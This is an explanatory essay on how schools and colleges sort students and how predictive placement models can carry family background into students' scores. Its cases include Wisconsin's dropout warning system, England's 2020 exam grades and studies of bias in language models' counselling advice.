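# Predicting aptitude from background: student placement and the risk of freezing social position

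## How schools sort students and what prediction adds

Tracking means teaching students in separate classes, programmes or schools according to their measured or expected attainment. Most school systems do some of it. A student may go to a different school from the neighbours' children at eleven, take a slower maths course at fourteen, or spend the first term of college in a class that earns no credit. Schools and colleges usually base these placements on a test, a teacher's judgement or a family's choice. Some have begun to use a statistical model that estimates, from a student's past records, how likely the student is to succeed in the harder course. Family background has already shaped those records, and the course a student takes shapes later results. The prediction may therefore help determine how far a student gets, as well as estimate it.

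### Forms of sorting

England's eleven-plus is a well-known case of sorting by school. In *Grammar schools in England*, a briefing for members of parliament, Long, Danechi and Maisuria (2023) trace the system to how officials interpreted the Education Act of 1944. Children sat an exam at the end of primary school, and those who did well went to grammar schools, which gave an academic education. Most others went to secondary moderns, where teaching was more general and practical, and a few went to technical schools. In 1965 a Labour government asked local authorities to move to comprehensive schools, which admit children of all abilities, and over the following years most grammar schools closed or merged. In January 2022 the 163 that remained had around 188,000 pupils, 5.3% of those in state secondary schools. Around 100,000 children sit the eleven-plus each year, according to *Facts and figures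 about grammar schools* by Comprehensive Future, a group that campaigns against selection.

The Netherlands sorts the whole age group into secondary school tracks. Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2026), in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, describe five main tracks for pupils who started secondary school in 2015 and 2016. Three were vocational and two, HAVO and VWO, led to university studies. Schools could also combine neighbouring tracks, so there were nine possible starting points in all. Most German states divide children earlier, at about ten, and the Gymnasium is the main school that prepares pupils for university.

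Individual schools also sort their pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that reviews research on teaching, distinguishes two common methods. Streaming places a pupil in the same level of group for all or most subjects. Setting groups pupils separately for each subject, so a child might be in the top set for maths and a middle set for English. Tes, a magazine for teachers, quotes the education researcher John Jerrim, who wrote in 2019 that almost every secondary school and almost half of Year 5 classes (ages nine and ten) in England used setting or streaming for maths.

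American high schools do much of their tracking through the choice of course. Honours classes cover a subject at a more demanding level than ordinary classes. In maths, the usual dividing line is algebra. *Accelerating Opportunity* (Dee and Huffaker, 2026) describes how the Sequoia Union High School District, in California's Bay Area, used to place its ninth graders (about age fourteen). Students at or below grade level took remedial pre-algebra, algebra with extra lesson time, or ordinary algebra. Students above grade level went straight to geometry or a more advanced course. Because each maths course prepares students for the next, those who start a year behind have to make up that year to reach the most advanced courses before leaving school.

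Colleges then sort students again. At least 71% of American colleges use a test to track students into courses (Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez, 2021, *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*). Students who score too low take remedial (or "developmental") courses, for which they pay tuition but earn no credit towards a degree.

Detracking is the attempt to end or delay such separation. Bridge Michigan, a news site, followed the Troy school district, which proposed merging its separate maths tracks for sixth and seventh grade into a single course and letting students choose algebra in the eighth. Other districts have gone further and dropped honours classes. Some parents, students and teachers objected, telling WBUR in *The push to eliminate honors programs in schools* (2025) that the change limits learning for everyone. In the other direction, the US education secretary,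 Linda McMahon, has said that elementary school is not too early to sort children towards careers in the skilled trades. Ma's *Tracking Students in Grade School Will Not Set Them Up for Success* (2026) responds to that remark.

### Who decides, and what a model changes

Schools usually place students by test scores, teachers' judgement or parental choice, and each method has a weakness. Everyone answers the same questions on a test, but it samples only a few hours of a child's life. A teacher has watched the child work for months, but may also be influenced by the child's accent, manners and parents. Parental choice lets families decide, but it favours those who know how the system works. Many places combine the three. In the Dutch system, the teacher gave provisional advice, and a later test score could require the teacher to consider raising it. Families could choose the advised track or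 an easier one, but only rarely a harder one.

In 2015, California's Math Placement Act limited teachers' role in placement by requiring districts to use transparent methods that leave little to discretion. The Sequoia district used a fixed chart that matched each combination of middle-school grades and test scores to a course.

A placement model replaces the chart with a forecast. Its builders start from the records of earlier students who took the harder course, such as their school grades and test results, and note who passed. A computer finds the weighting of those records that best predicts a pass. For each new student the model then produces a score, often a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and the college sets a cutoff *c*. The rule is short:

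place the student in the higher track if *p* ≥ *c*, and in the lower track otherwise.

With a cutoff of 0.60, a student at 0.61 starts college-level maths and a student at 0.59 starts the remedial course, though their forecasts hardly differ. Raising the cutoff puts more students in a lower track than they could manage (underplacement), while lowering it puts more in a higher track than they can manage (overplacement). Someone has to judge which mistake is worse, because the data alone can't determine where the cutoff should be.

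Unlike a single test, a model of this kind can use years of a student's work, so one bad day counts for less. It also ties the decision to a stated outcome, which a teacher's advice may never do. These are good reasons to try it, as Bergman and colleagues did in a trial at seven New York colleges. But a student's score depends on how other people with similar records fared. If the model includes the school a student came from, and earlier students from that school mostly failed, a new student from there starts with a lower score, whatever their own grades.

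The records also measure something different from what the college wants to find out. Long and colleagues quote Stephen Byers, then schools minister, who in 1998 defined ability as "what a child has already achieved" and aptitude as "the potential to develop a skill or talent". The Queen Rania Foundation's *Setting and streaming*, a licensed edition of the Education Endowment Foundation's guidance, similarly uses the word "attainment" rather than "ability" because schools mostly group pupils by current performance. A placement model uses attainment as its input, but administrators are likely to treat its output as a measure of aptitude. That may do little harm when two students have had the same teaching and the same help at home, but when they have not, they may have quite different potential despite having the same grade.

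### How a prediction could confirm itself

The worry about prediction in placement is a chain with four links.

1. Family background shapes the score, because income, earlier schooling and help at home affect the grades and test results behind it.
2. The school or college uses the score to choose the track.
3. The track changes what the student learns, through its syllabus, pace, teachers and classmates.
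4. The student's later results seem to confirm the score, and they enter the data that trains the next model.

Suppose two students would do equally well in algebra, but one had a private tutor and arrives with better marks. The school puts that student in algebra and the other in pre-algebra. Two years later the first is well ahead. The records will show that the marks correctly predicted the gap, but not how the second student would have done in algebra, because the school put that student in pre-algebra instead.

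If background had no influence on the score, the rest of the chain could still hold some students back, but not because of their background. If students learned at least as much in the lower track as in the higher one, placement there would do no academic harm. If nobody used the later results to judge or retrain the model, the harm would not spread to later students. Each link is a separate factual claim that needs its own evidence.

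The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named this sort of loop in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defining it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. In the essay's main illustration, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The person who started the rumour can then point to the failure as proof, which is why Merton wrote of a "reign of error". In another example, white Americans who believed Black Americans to be inferior withheld money from Black Americans' education, then cited the small number of Black graduates as evidence. Mississippi at the time spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil.

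Placement does not fit Merton's definition exactly, because the rumour about the bank was false, whereas a forecast that a student has a 55% chance of passing algebra may be accurate. The mistake comes later, when the school treats a poor result in the lower track as proof that the student never belonged in the higher one. The term self-fulfilling assignment covers this wider case, in which a placement helps cause the result that people then use to justify it.

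Merton also mentioned, in a footnote, the opposite case of a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. This would happen if a college predicted that a student would fail, gave the student extra teaching in a good remedial course, and the student then passed. The same low score could therefore hold a student back or help them, depending largely on what the lower track offers.

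Ten years after Merton's essay, the British sociologist Michael Young published *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, a satire written while the eleven-plus was in force across most of England. Young is traditionally credited with inventing the word "meritocracy", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) traces it to print two years earlier. In Young's imagined Britain, as summarised in Civil and Himsworth's *Meritocracy*, the state ranks each citizen by the formula "I.Q. + Effort = Merit". The successful take ever larger rewards and become a rigid elite above a powerless underclass.

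Merton and Young describe different dangers. Merton's loop begins with a mistake, so a more accurate placement model would partly address it. Greater accuracy would not address Young's concern, because the society he describes could measure merit perfectly and still be miserable for the people at the bottom.

### The case for sorting, and the case against

The main argument for tracking is that students are easier to teach together when they are at a similar level. If half a class has mastered fractions and the other half has not, any lesson will bore some students or lose others. Dee and Huffaker, who studied a detracking reform, explain the argument that teaching to the middle of a tracked class comes close to the right speed for more of the students. This argument does not assume that talent is fixed. A student who is behind today, for whatever reason, may learn more from a lesson that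 begins at that student's level. Oakes, a critic of tracking, records in *Tracking* a further claim by some supporters, that the most able students need separate programmes to develop their talents fully.

Scores also have advantages. Schools whose courses differ in level need some way to place students, so scores should be compared with the judgement of teachers and counsellors, who may have biases they are unaware of. A student who is quiet, or whose parents never come to the school, may do better under a rule that counts marks and ignores impressions. People can also inspect a written rule and argue about it. But even a rule applied equally to everyone carries forward any inequality in the records. Under the Sequoia district's rule, Black and Hispanic students were more likely to count as below grade level, and the maths classes divided along racial and ethnic lines.

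Critics of tracking doubt that students in the lower group get teaching better suited to their level, as the theory promises. Schools may give the most experienced teachers to the top groups. Teachers who expect little of their students may cover less material and set duller work, and the students may come to expect little of themselves. Moving up becomes harder each month as the higher group covers material that the lower group does not. Critics add that tracking separates children by race and income within schools whose overall enrollment is mixed, and that students who see nobody like themselves in advanced classes are less likely to apply.

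Much of the disagreement is about whether students in a lower track get different teaching or just less of it. Supporters and critics could agree on every principle and still disagree about a particular school, depending on who teaches the bottom set and how often students move out of it.

### Two terms from the research

Comparing students in the higher track with students in the lower one does not isolate the effect of the tracks, because the two groups differed before they started. A regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing students just above the cutoff with students just below it, who are otherwise nearly alike.

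On the Dutch test, for example, scores ran from 501 to 550, and a pupil whose teacher had advised the HAVO track qualified for reconsideration with a 540 but not a 539. A lucky guess or a poor night's sleep can change a score by one point, so pupils just above and just below the cutoff should be similar in family income, motivation and everything else. If their later results differ, the likely cause is that only one group qualified for reconsideration.

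Reaching the cutoff of 540 did not guarantee a higher track, because the teacher could refuse, and researchers have to allow for this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of pupils just below the cutoff and 40% of those just above it move up, and that 20% of the first group and 26% of the second eventually finish a higher track. Reaching the cutoff then raises the finishing rate by 6 percentage points, but it causes only 30 more pupils in every hundred to move up. Dividing 6 by 30 gives 0.2, so for those pupils, moving up raises the chance of finishing a higher track by 20 percentage points. This calculation assumes that reaching the cutoff affects results only through the move. It also applies only to pupils near the cutoff, and a pupil far below it might fare quite differently in the higher track.

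An effect size puts results from different tests on one scale. It is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation.

If a test has a standard deviation of 100 points and one group averages 20 points more than another, the effect size is 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. An average effect near zero can hide a gain for strong students and an equal loss for weak ones, so a study of tracking needs to report results for each group separately.

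## How family background gets into a predicted score

Family background can affect a placement model's score in four ways. The model's builders may include race, income or parents' education as inputs. They may leave those out but include facts correlated with them, such as which school a student attends. Grades and test results reflect the teaching and help a student has had. The outcome the model predicts, such as finishing a degree, may also depend on a family's money.

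### Background as an input

Some systems use background openly. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, and its inputs included race, gender and family income. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction explained in a guide for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, that it used demographic attributes to compare each student with "the most similar group of students possible".

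There is a statistical reason for doing this, because every test score is partly luck. A student's true level, in this sense, is the average they would get over many versions of the test. The test's reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true level, so a test with no luck in it would have a reliability of 1. If the school also knows the average for the student's group, the best estimate of the student's true level is:

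estimate = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × group mean.

Suppose that *r* is 0.8 and that two students, Ana and Ben, both score 100. Ana's group averages 95 and Ben's averages 105.

Ana: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 95 = 99

Ben: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 105 = 101

A cutoff of 100 puts Ben in the higher track and Ana in the lower one, although they did equally well on the test. Students from Ana's group need a test score of 101.25 for the higher track, while students from Ben's need only 98.75.

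The estimates are right on average. In a group that averages 95, more students have a true level just below 100 than just above it, so someone who scores 100 is more likely to have had a good day than a bad one. In Ben's group the reverse holds. If everyone who scored 100 sat the test again, those from Ana's group would average about 99 and those from Ben's about 101. A school that ignored the groups and estimated 100 for everybody would overrate the students in Ana's position by a point and underrate those in Ben's by a point. (This assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the test is equally reliable in both groups.)

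But Ana is one person, and her true level might be 103. Her estimate is lower than Ben's only because of how other people did. Economists use the term statistical discrimination for treating people differently because of accurate information about their group. It can happen without any dislike of the group or mistake in the arithmetic, but it still gives two students different results for the same performance, and Ana can do nothing about the part of the estimate that comes from her group. The formula also doesn't account for why her group's average is lower, so bad teaching and bad health would have the same effect on her estimate.

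Better evidence about the individual reduces the problem. Averaging two equally good tests raises the reliability from 0.8 to about 0.89. If Ana and Ben both average 100 on the two tests, their estimates become 99.4 and 100.6. The cutoff still separates them, but Ana's group now needs 1.25 extra marks instead of 2.5.

A placement model can behave this way even if nobody writes this formula into it. If its builders train it to make as few errors as possible, and a student's own records are noisy, it will give some weight to any group membership that improves the forecast.

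### Facts that stand in for background

A predictive model that leaves out family income may still include a proxy for it, a recorded fact such as a postcode or school that carries information about income. Where rich and poor families live in different districts, a child's school reveals much of what an income record would. A language model can pick up similar clues from a student's own words.

A Dutch study gives some idea of how much these kinds of information overlap. In *Beyond Parents?*, Garcia-Bernardo, Jaspers and colleagues (2025) used government records on 188,011 children in their last year of primary school in 2010. They linked each child to parents, grandparents, classmates, neighbours and other members of the household. They trained models on 80% of the children and used the rest to test how well the models predicted who had completed university by 2023, when they were about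 24 or 25.

The main measure was a correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model with only basic facts such as gender, birth year, migration background and disability reached 0.19. Adding the parents' education and income, with a few other facts about the immediate family, raised this to 0.32. Adding everything else, including the grandparents, the school and the neighbourhood, raised it only to about 0.35. A neural network that could use the links between people made only 247 more correct predictions than ordinary logistic regression among 37,603 children.

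Information about parents therefore accounts for most of the predictive power of such records, but that power is limited. The full model was correct for 70.0% of the children, while predicting that nobody would complete university would have been correct for 61.6%. Many children of graduates do not finish a degree, and many children of non-graduates do. The models also had no school marks or test results, so they show how well background predicts completion on its own and do not indicate how accurate a placement model could be.

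Schools and neighbourhoods may still affect children, even though adding data about them improved the prediction only slightly. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues suggest that well-off parents tend to live in well-off areas and choose well-off schools, so facts about the area and school largely repeat what the parents' records already contain. If so, a model without the parents' records could recover some of the same information from the school and area. The study tested these facts only in addition to the parents' records, so it does not measure how much a model could recover without those records.

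### Unequal records and unequal outcomes

A model that used only a student's own record could still carry family background into the score. Marks do not show which students had a tutor or lost their maths teacher halfway through the year. Other school records depend even more on circumstances. The Wisconsin department rated students as high risk for "mobility" if they had changed schools more than once in the previous year, and for discipline if they had been out of school on suspension for three days or more. A child has little say in whether the family moves, and a suspension reflects the school's decision as well as the student's conduct.

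The same mark may also predict results more accurately for some students than for others. Sparks (2024), in *College-Success Algorithms Often Get It Wrong for Students of Color*, reports that average scores on the ACT and SAT, the main American college entrance tests, strongly predict later results but are closely linked to race. Low scores predicted whether students would earn a degree less accurately for Black and Hispanic students than for White students.

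Even if the marks are fair, a predicted score can pick up family background from the outcome it is built to predict. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues cite American research in which strong students from poor families were less likely to finish a bachelor's degree than weak students from rich ones. In their own Dutch data, 64% of children with at least one highly educated parent completed university, compared with 19% of children whose parents had finished only primary school, and gaps remained between children who did equally well at school.

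A model trained to predict degrees would therefore correctly give the poorer of two equally able students a lower score. A college that treated the score as a measure of aptitude would mistake a lack of money for a lack of ability. The outcome may also reflect earlier placement, since the Dutch children had entered separate tracks at about twelve. The data also don't show how students would have done in courses they were never allowed to take, a gap known as selective labels.

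A college can limit this problem by predicting something narrower, such as whether a student will pass the next maths course. Family money affects that less than it affects whether the student finishes a degree within eight years.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* recounts that in 2011 the state's education department asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts, but Governor Scott Walker cut the money from the budget. The department began piloting DEWS in 2012. Twice a year, schools received a list of students with a green, yellow or red mark beside each name.

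The department trained the models on the five most recent groups of students whose graduation results it had, using more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, attendance, race, family income, and features of the school such as its size. The department labeled a student high risk if the predicted chance of graduating on time was below 78.5% even after adding a margin of error, usually about three points. About 11% of students received this label each year.

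*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared eighth-grade forecasts for roughly 215,000 students with their later outcomes. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, as did 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The system clearly separated students by risk, although it understated the chance of graduating in every group.

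The Markup described the accuracy less favorably, reporting that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Both descriptions are fair. A student whose chance of graduating is 70%, well below the state average of about 90%, may need help, but most such students will graduate. Calling the label a prediction of failure makes it sound far more certain than it was. Teachers and principals could easily have read it that way, since many told The Markup they had received little training on how the system made its forecasts.

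The Markup also found that false alarms were significantly more common for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In their results, White students appeared riskier than non-White students who were just as likely to drop out. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the system had given White students a score of around 35% and non-White students a score closer to 60%.

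Both findings can be true if false alarms are counted as a share of the students who graduate. The figures below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Students labelled high risk | 300 | 50 |
| Labelled students who graduate | 200 | 38 |
| All students who graduate | 850 | 968 |
| Share of labelled students who graduate | 67% | 76% |
| Share of graduates who had the label | 24% | 4% |

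The label is more often right about group A, since a smaller share of its labelled students graduate. But a graduate from group A is about six times as likely as one from group B to have been labelled. This happens because the system labels many more students in group A, where more students drop out.

Which figure matters more depends on what a school does with the label. If high-risk students get tutoring, overstating the risk for White students moves them ahead of non-White students who need the help just as much. If the label leads to something students would rather avoid, the false alarms do more damage. The Markup found one such use in Racine, where middle schools once used DEWS, a tool meant to direct help, to select students for a programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom.

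Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity at the boundary between moderate and high risk to test whether the high-risk label helped. They estimated that it raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have made no difference.

They also compared a model that used all the records, including those of individual students, with one that used only facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. They used each model to select the 11% of students with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. Of those selected using all the records, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected using only school and district facts, so individual records improved the selection by only seven percentage points. Among students in the same school environment, test scores, race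 and gender were only weakly related to whether they graduated.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the seven points hardly matter for directing help. Both groups are far below the state average, and support that raised each student's chances by five points would produce as many extra graduates in either group. The seven points would matter a good deal for placement, though. A model that uses only the school gives every student there the same score, however strong the student. With data like Wisconsin's, even a model that uses all the available information would get much of its accuracy from distinguishing between schools.

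Wisconsin may be an extreme case. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the students who leave without a diploma, and over 90% of the students in those five qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same pattern in a place like New York City.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, telling districts that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. In August 2026 the department still described the system's future on its website as under evaluation.

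### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, went further and built the school's past results into each student's grade. The government had cancelled the summer exams because of Covid-19, so Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were far higher than usual. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), they would have raised the share of A-level entries awarded the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Some schools had also graded more generously than others. Ofqual therefore replaced most of the teachers' grades with calculated ones.

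Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through the method for a school with 35 students in a subject:

1. Over the previous three years, 42.7% of the school's students in the subject had achieved a B or better.
2. Ofqual compared the students' results in earlier exams. Going by national patterns, it would have expected 38.3% of the past students and 43.7% of the 2020 students to reach a B, a rise of 5.4 percentage points.
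3. Some students had no earlier results on record, so Ofqual applied only 89% of that rise, or 4.8 points. This gave a prediction of 47.5%.
4. It then laid the teachers' ranking over the prediction. The top 17 students received a B or better.

As a formula, for each grade:

predicted share = past share + match rate × (expected share this year − expected share in past years).

A final national adjustment could move students who were close to a boundary between grades.

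A student's own earlier results counted only through their effect on the prediction for the whole group, and the teacher's grade usually did not count. The only individual evidence was the student's place in the ranking. In Ofqual's example, the student ranked 35th fails because 4 of the school's 89 past students had failed and the formula still predicted one failure. If no student at a school had achieved an A* in three years, and the new students' earlier results were similar to those of past students, the formula predicted no A* for anyone, however good the best student was.

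*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues that it is unfair to force individual grades to follow a school's record so closely, because a grade is supposed to reflect individual achievement. It accepts that a regulator might reasonably adjust teachers' grades based on how the school's grades and exam results had compared in the past.

Ofqual reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias, and the figures in its *Annex Q* (2020) broadly support this. *Annex Q* divides students into three groups by the level of deprivation where they live, and the table compares the best-off and worst-off groups.

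| Share of A-level entries at C or above | 2019 results | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off group | 80.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Worst-off group | 72.6% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

Teachers' grades had narrowed the gap, and the calculation reversed much of that narrowing, but the gap remained smaller than in 2019. At A or above, teachers' grades instead widened the gap from 7.6 to 8.4 points, and the calculation reduced it to 7.3.

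Whether the restored gap was unjust depends on which grades were more accurate, and nobody can know that without exams. Ofqual pointed to research finding that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades by more than other students'. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that checking for equal treatment of groups would not have settled the question, because a method that bases grades on past performance reproduces whatever was unfair in that performance.

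Family background also affected grades through class size. Past results are a poor guide for very small groups, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject. Those grades were generous, so students in small classes benefited. In Latin, where only 2.6% of schools had their grades set by the statistical method alone, the share of students with an A* was 19.2 percentage points above Ofqual's prediction. In maths, where 70.9% of schools had their grades set that way, the share was 0.2 points above the prediction. A school that could afford small classes was therefore more likely to keep its teachers' grades, although the formula did not include wealth.

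The government abandoned the calculated grades after a public outcry, which *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) describes, and the prime minister blamed them on a "mutant algorithm". Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) defines the final grade as the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Teachers' grades did not consistently favour advantaged or disadvantaged students. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that students in the most deprived areas improved relative to others, but grades rose slightly more at independent schools than elsewhere.

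### Models of college success

American colleges use similar forecasts for many purposes. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, cite a survey in which 89% of nearly 1,000 colleges and universities reported some investment in predictive analytics. To see how such models treat different racial groups, they built their own from a national survey that followed Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. Their models used 27 common predictors, including grades, family circumstances and high school characteristics, to predict which of the students who went on to four-year colleges would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to leave high school.

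The predictions were right about 77% of the time, but the errors ran in different directions for different groups.

| | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree, but the model predicted failure | 12% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Earned no degree, but the model predicted success | 65% | 73% | 33% | 28% |

The upper row shows percentages of the students who earned a degree, and the lower row shows percentages of those who did not. White and Asian students were much more likely to receive predictions that were too optimistic.

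The predictions also exaggerated real differences between groups. About 72% of White students and 63% of Hispanic students in the data earned a degree, but the model predicted success for 84% and 61%. Turning a probability into a yes or no can have this effect. If every student in a group has a 70% chance of earning a degree, a model that predicts success for anyone above 50% will predict it for all of them. A placement cutoff works the same way, so a modest difference in forecasts can become a large difference in who enters the higher track.

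Gándara and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the models, none of which removed the disparities completely. Giving more weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups made little difference, which suggests that a shortage of such examples was not the main cause. Adjusting the other inputs so that the groups looked more alike helped somewhat. Building a fairness requirement into the training worked best overall. Training a second model to correct the first reduced the differences in error rates but not the difference in how often the model predicted success.

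The study did not follow students whom a college had placed or rejected, so it shows how the model's errors are distributed but not how those errors affect students. According to Inside Higher Ed's summary of the risks, advisers may be less likely to recommend a demanding course or major to a student who the model predicts will fail.

### What removing race or income changes

Deleting background from the inputs is an obvious remedy, and it solves one problem, because two students with identical records then get identical scores. If the school in the earlier example replaces the group means with the overall average of 100, Ana and Ben both get an estimate of 100, and Ana's group no longer lowers hers.

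However, this deletion removes only the direct route. If everyone in Ana's group went to one school and everyone in Ben's to another, a model that includes the school's name could again predict 99 and 101. The tutor would still affect the marks, and money would still affect who finishes a degree.

Two studies that Gándara and colleagues review suggest that removing sensitive facts about students from a prediction model can make little practical difference. At a large research university, Yu and colleagues found that removing such facts, including whether a student belonged to an underrepresented minority, did not change the accuracy of dropout predictions and left racial disparities largely in place. Bird and colleagues found that leaving out such facts changed accuracy by less than 1% at Virginia's community colleges.

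Removing background from a model can hurt the students it is meant to protect. Suppose tutoring adds five points to a test score but does nothing for later work in the course. A model that includes family income could predict better work from a poorer student who scores 100, and probably had no tutor, than from a richer student with the same score. Without income, the model would treat the two scores as equal. Whether including background raises or lowers a disadvantaged student's predicted score depends on the outcome the model is trained to predict and on how well the test measures each group.

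A college also needs records of students' race and income to check whether its errors affect some groups more than others. It can keep these records for that purpose without using them to calculate the score.

Background would still affect the decision if schools dropped the model and went back to grades or human judgement. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) compares predictive models with Danish colleges' admission criteria. One type of neural network was more evenly accurate across socio-economic groups than the existing criteria, especially for students whom colleges had admitted through human assessment. This improvement meant giving up some of the possible gain in overall accuracy.

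### Accurate predictions and past injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that even accurate predictions may be objectionable. Suppose a student learned little because the authorities unjustly underfunded a school. If a college then relies on the student's low score, the original injustice also keeps the student out of the higher track. Hellman calls this compounding injustice and holds that people have a reason to avoid it even if they played no part in the original wrong. Other reasons may outweigh it, such as the harm of putting students in a course they cannot manage.

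One difficulty is that the argument depends on what caused a disadvantage. Two students may be equally far behind, one because she went to an unjustly funded school and the other because he was ill for a year. It is not obvious that a college should place them differently, and the college will rarely know enough to tell them apart.

Benjamin Eidelson, another legal scholar, doubts that compounding injustice is the best account of what is wrong. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson puts more weight on the pattern that accurate sorting produces across society. When qualifications are spread unequally between groups, a procedure that tracks them closely will reproduce the inequality more faithfully than a cruder one. On this view the scale of the practice matters. One college with a strict cutoff may do little harm, but if most colleges used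 the same forecast, they could keep a whole group out of the courses that lead to better jobs.

Neither objection rules out collecting the facts or making the forecast, because a school can use the same information to help the student. Given an estimate of 99, it could place Ana in the lower track, or it could place her in the higher one with an extra hour of maths each week. Gándara and colleagues similarly suggest that a college could give disadvantaged students more financial aid if a model predicts worse results for them.

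This reply holds only if the help exists and the score is used for nothing else. Wisconsin's schools had the forecasts, but the evidence that students benefited is weak. Some students told The Markup that the high-risk label was stigmatising and discouraging. The grants that the governor cut in 2011 would have sent money to struggling districts without labelling any child.

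## What language models recommend when told a student's background

A placement model learns from the records of earlier students, so its builders can check its forecasts against who passed. A general language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next word in a large body of text and is not trained to predict who will pass algebra. It will still recommend a maths course if a teacher describes a student and asks which one is suitable. Where the description has gaps, the recommendation may rest on what the training text associates with students of that kind.

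*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) looked for associations between background and aptitude in language models' internal representations of concepts. Google's Gemma 2 models linked high income with suitability for gifted classes and college. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had few significant links of this sort.

The result can resemble the group-mean formula, which gives a group's average more weight when a school knows less about the student. But the formula uses real test scores, while a language model relies on associations from whatever people happened to write, and nobody has checked those against students' results.

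### An experiment with invented students

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, measured how much labelling a student changes the advice language models give. They wrote 900 short descriptions of American school students. The descriptions covered ten kinds of decision, including course placement, gifted classes and plans after graduation, at nine levels of detail. The least detailed gave only a label, such as "a low-income student". Others added a teacher's impressions, or figures such as a grade average of 2.8 out of 4 and 88% attendance.

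Each of the 900 vignettes came in 15 versions that differed only in the label given to the student. The control version said "a student", and the other 14 gave a race and gender, a social class or an immigrant background. The researchers told six models to answer as a school counsellor with 15 years' experience. For each version, they asked three questions, each with four possible answers scored from 1 to 4. On course placement, for example, the options ranged from remedial to advanced or honours classes. In all, the models gave 243,000 answers.

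When the models had only the label, they favoured affluent students. In graduation planning, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the control and affluent students 0.39 above it, a gap of almost one point on a scale from 1 to 4. In college counselling, the figures were 0.42 below and 0.47 above. The models also steered affluent students towards advanced courses and gifted programmes more often.

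A lower rating for a low-income student could be accurate as a forecast of graduation, since family money affects who finishes a degree. But the graduation-planning score also included a question about the student's potential, and the vignettes contained nothing about ability.

The gaps shrank when the vignettes included facts such as grades and attendance. Across the four social classes, the average absolute difference from the control fell from 0.31 with only a label to 0.08 when grades and attendance were middling. For racial groups, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06. A difference of 0.08 is equivalent to the label moving 8 in every 100 students by one step on the scale. Some of that may be chance, because random variation keeps the average absolute difference above zero even when labels have no effect.

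Concrete figures reduced the gaps much more than vague praise or criticism from a teacher did. Across all groups, the average difference was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures. The smaller gap is more relevant to placement, because a school choosing a student's maths course normally has the student's grades.

Adamczyk and colleagues compared each label with the control at each level of detail, for the six decisions where the three questions gave reasonably consistent answers. Of these 756 comparisons, 111 (14.7%) were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, including both favourable and unfavourable differences. The label may still have had a small, undetected effect in the rest.

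Several results also differed from what research on human prejudice would suggest. With only a label, African American girls scored 0.37 above the control in college counselling, although research has found that teachers tend to underestimate African American students. Other results matched known human biases. Asian girls scored 0.36 above the control in college counselling, and teachers also tend to expect more of Asian students. Hispanic boys scored below the control for gifted classes and extracurricular activities. When a vignette described a student in vaguely negative terms, nearly every labelled group did better than the unlabelled student. African American boys, for instance, scored 0.56 above the control for gifted classes. The researchers suspect that developers overcorrected in some cases when trying to remove prejudice, but the experiment could not test this.

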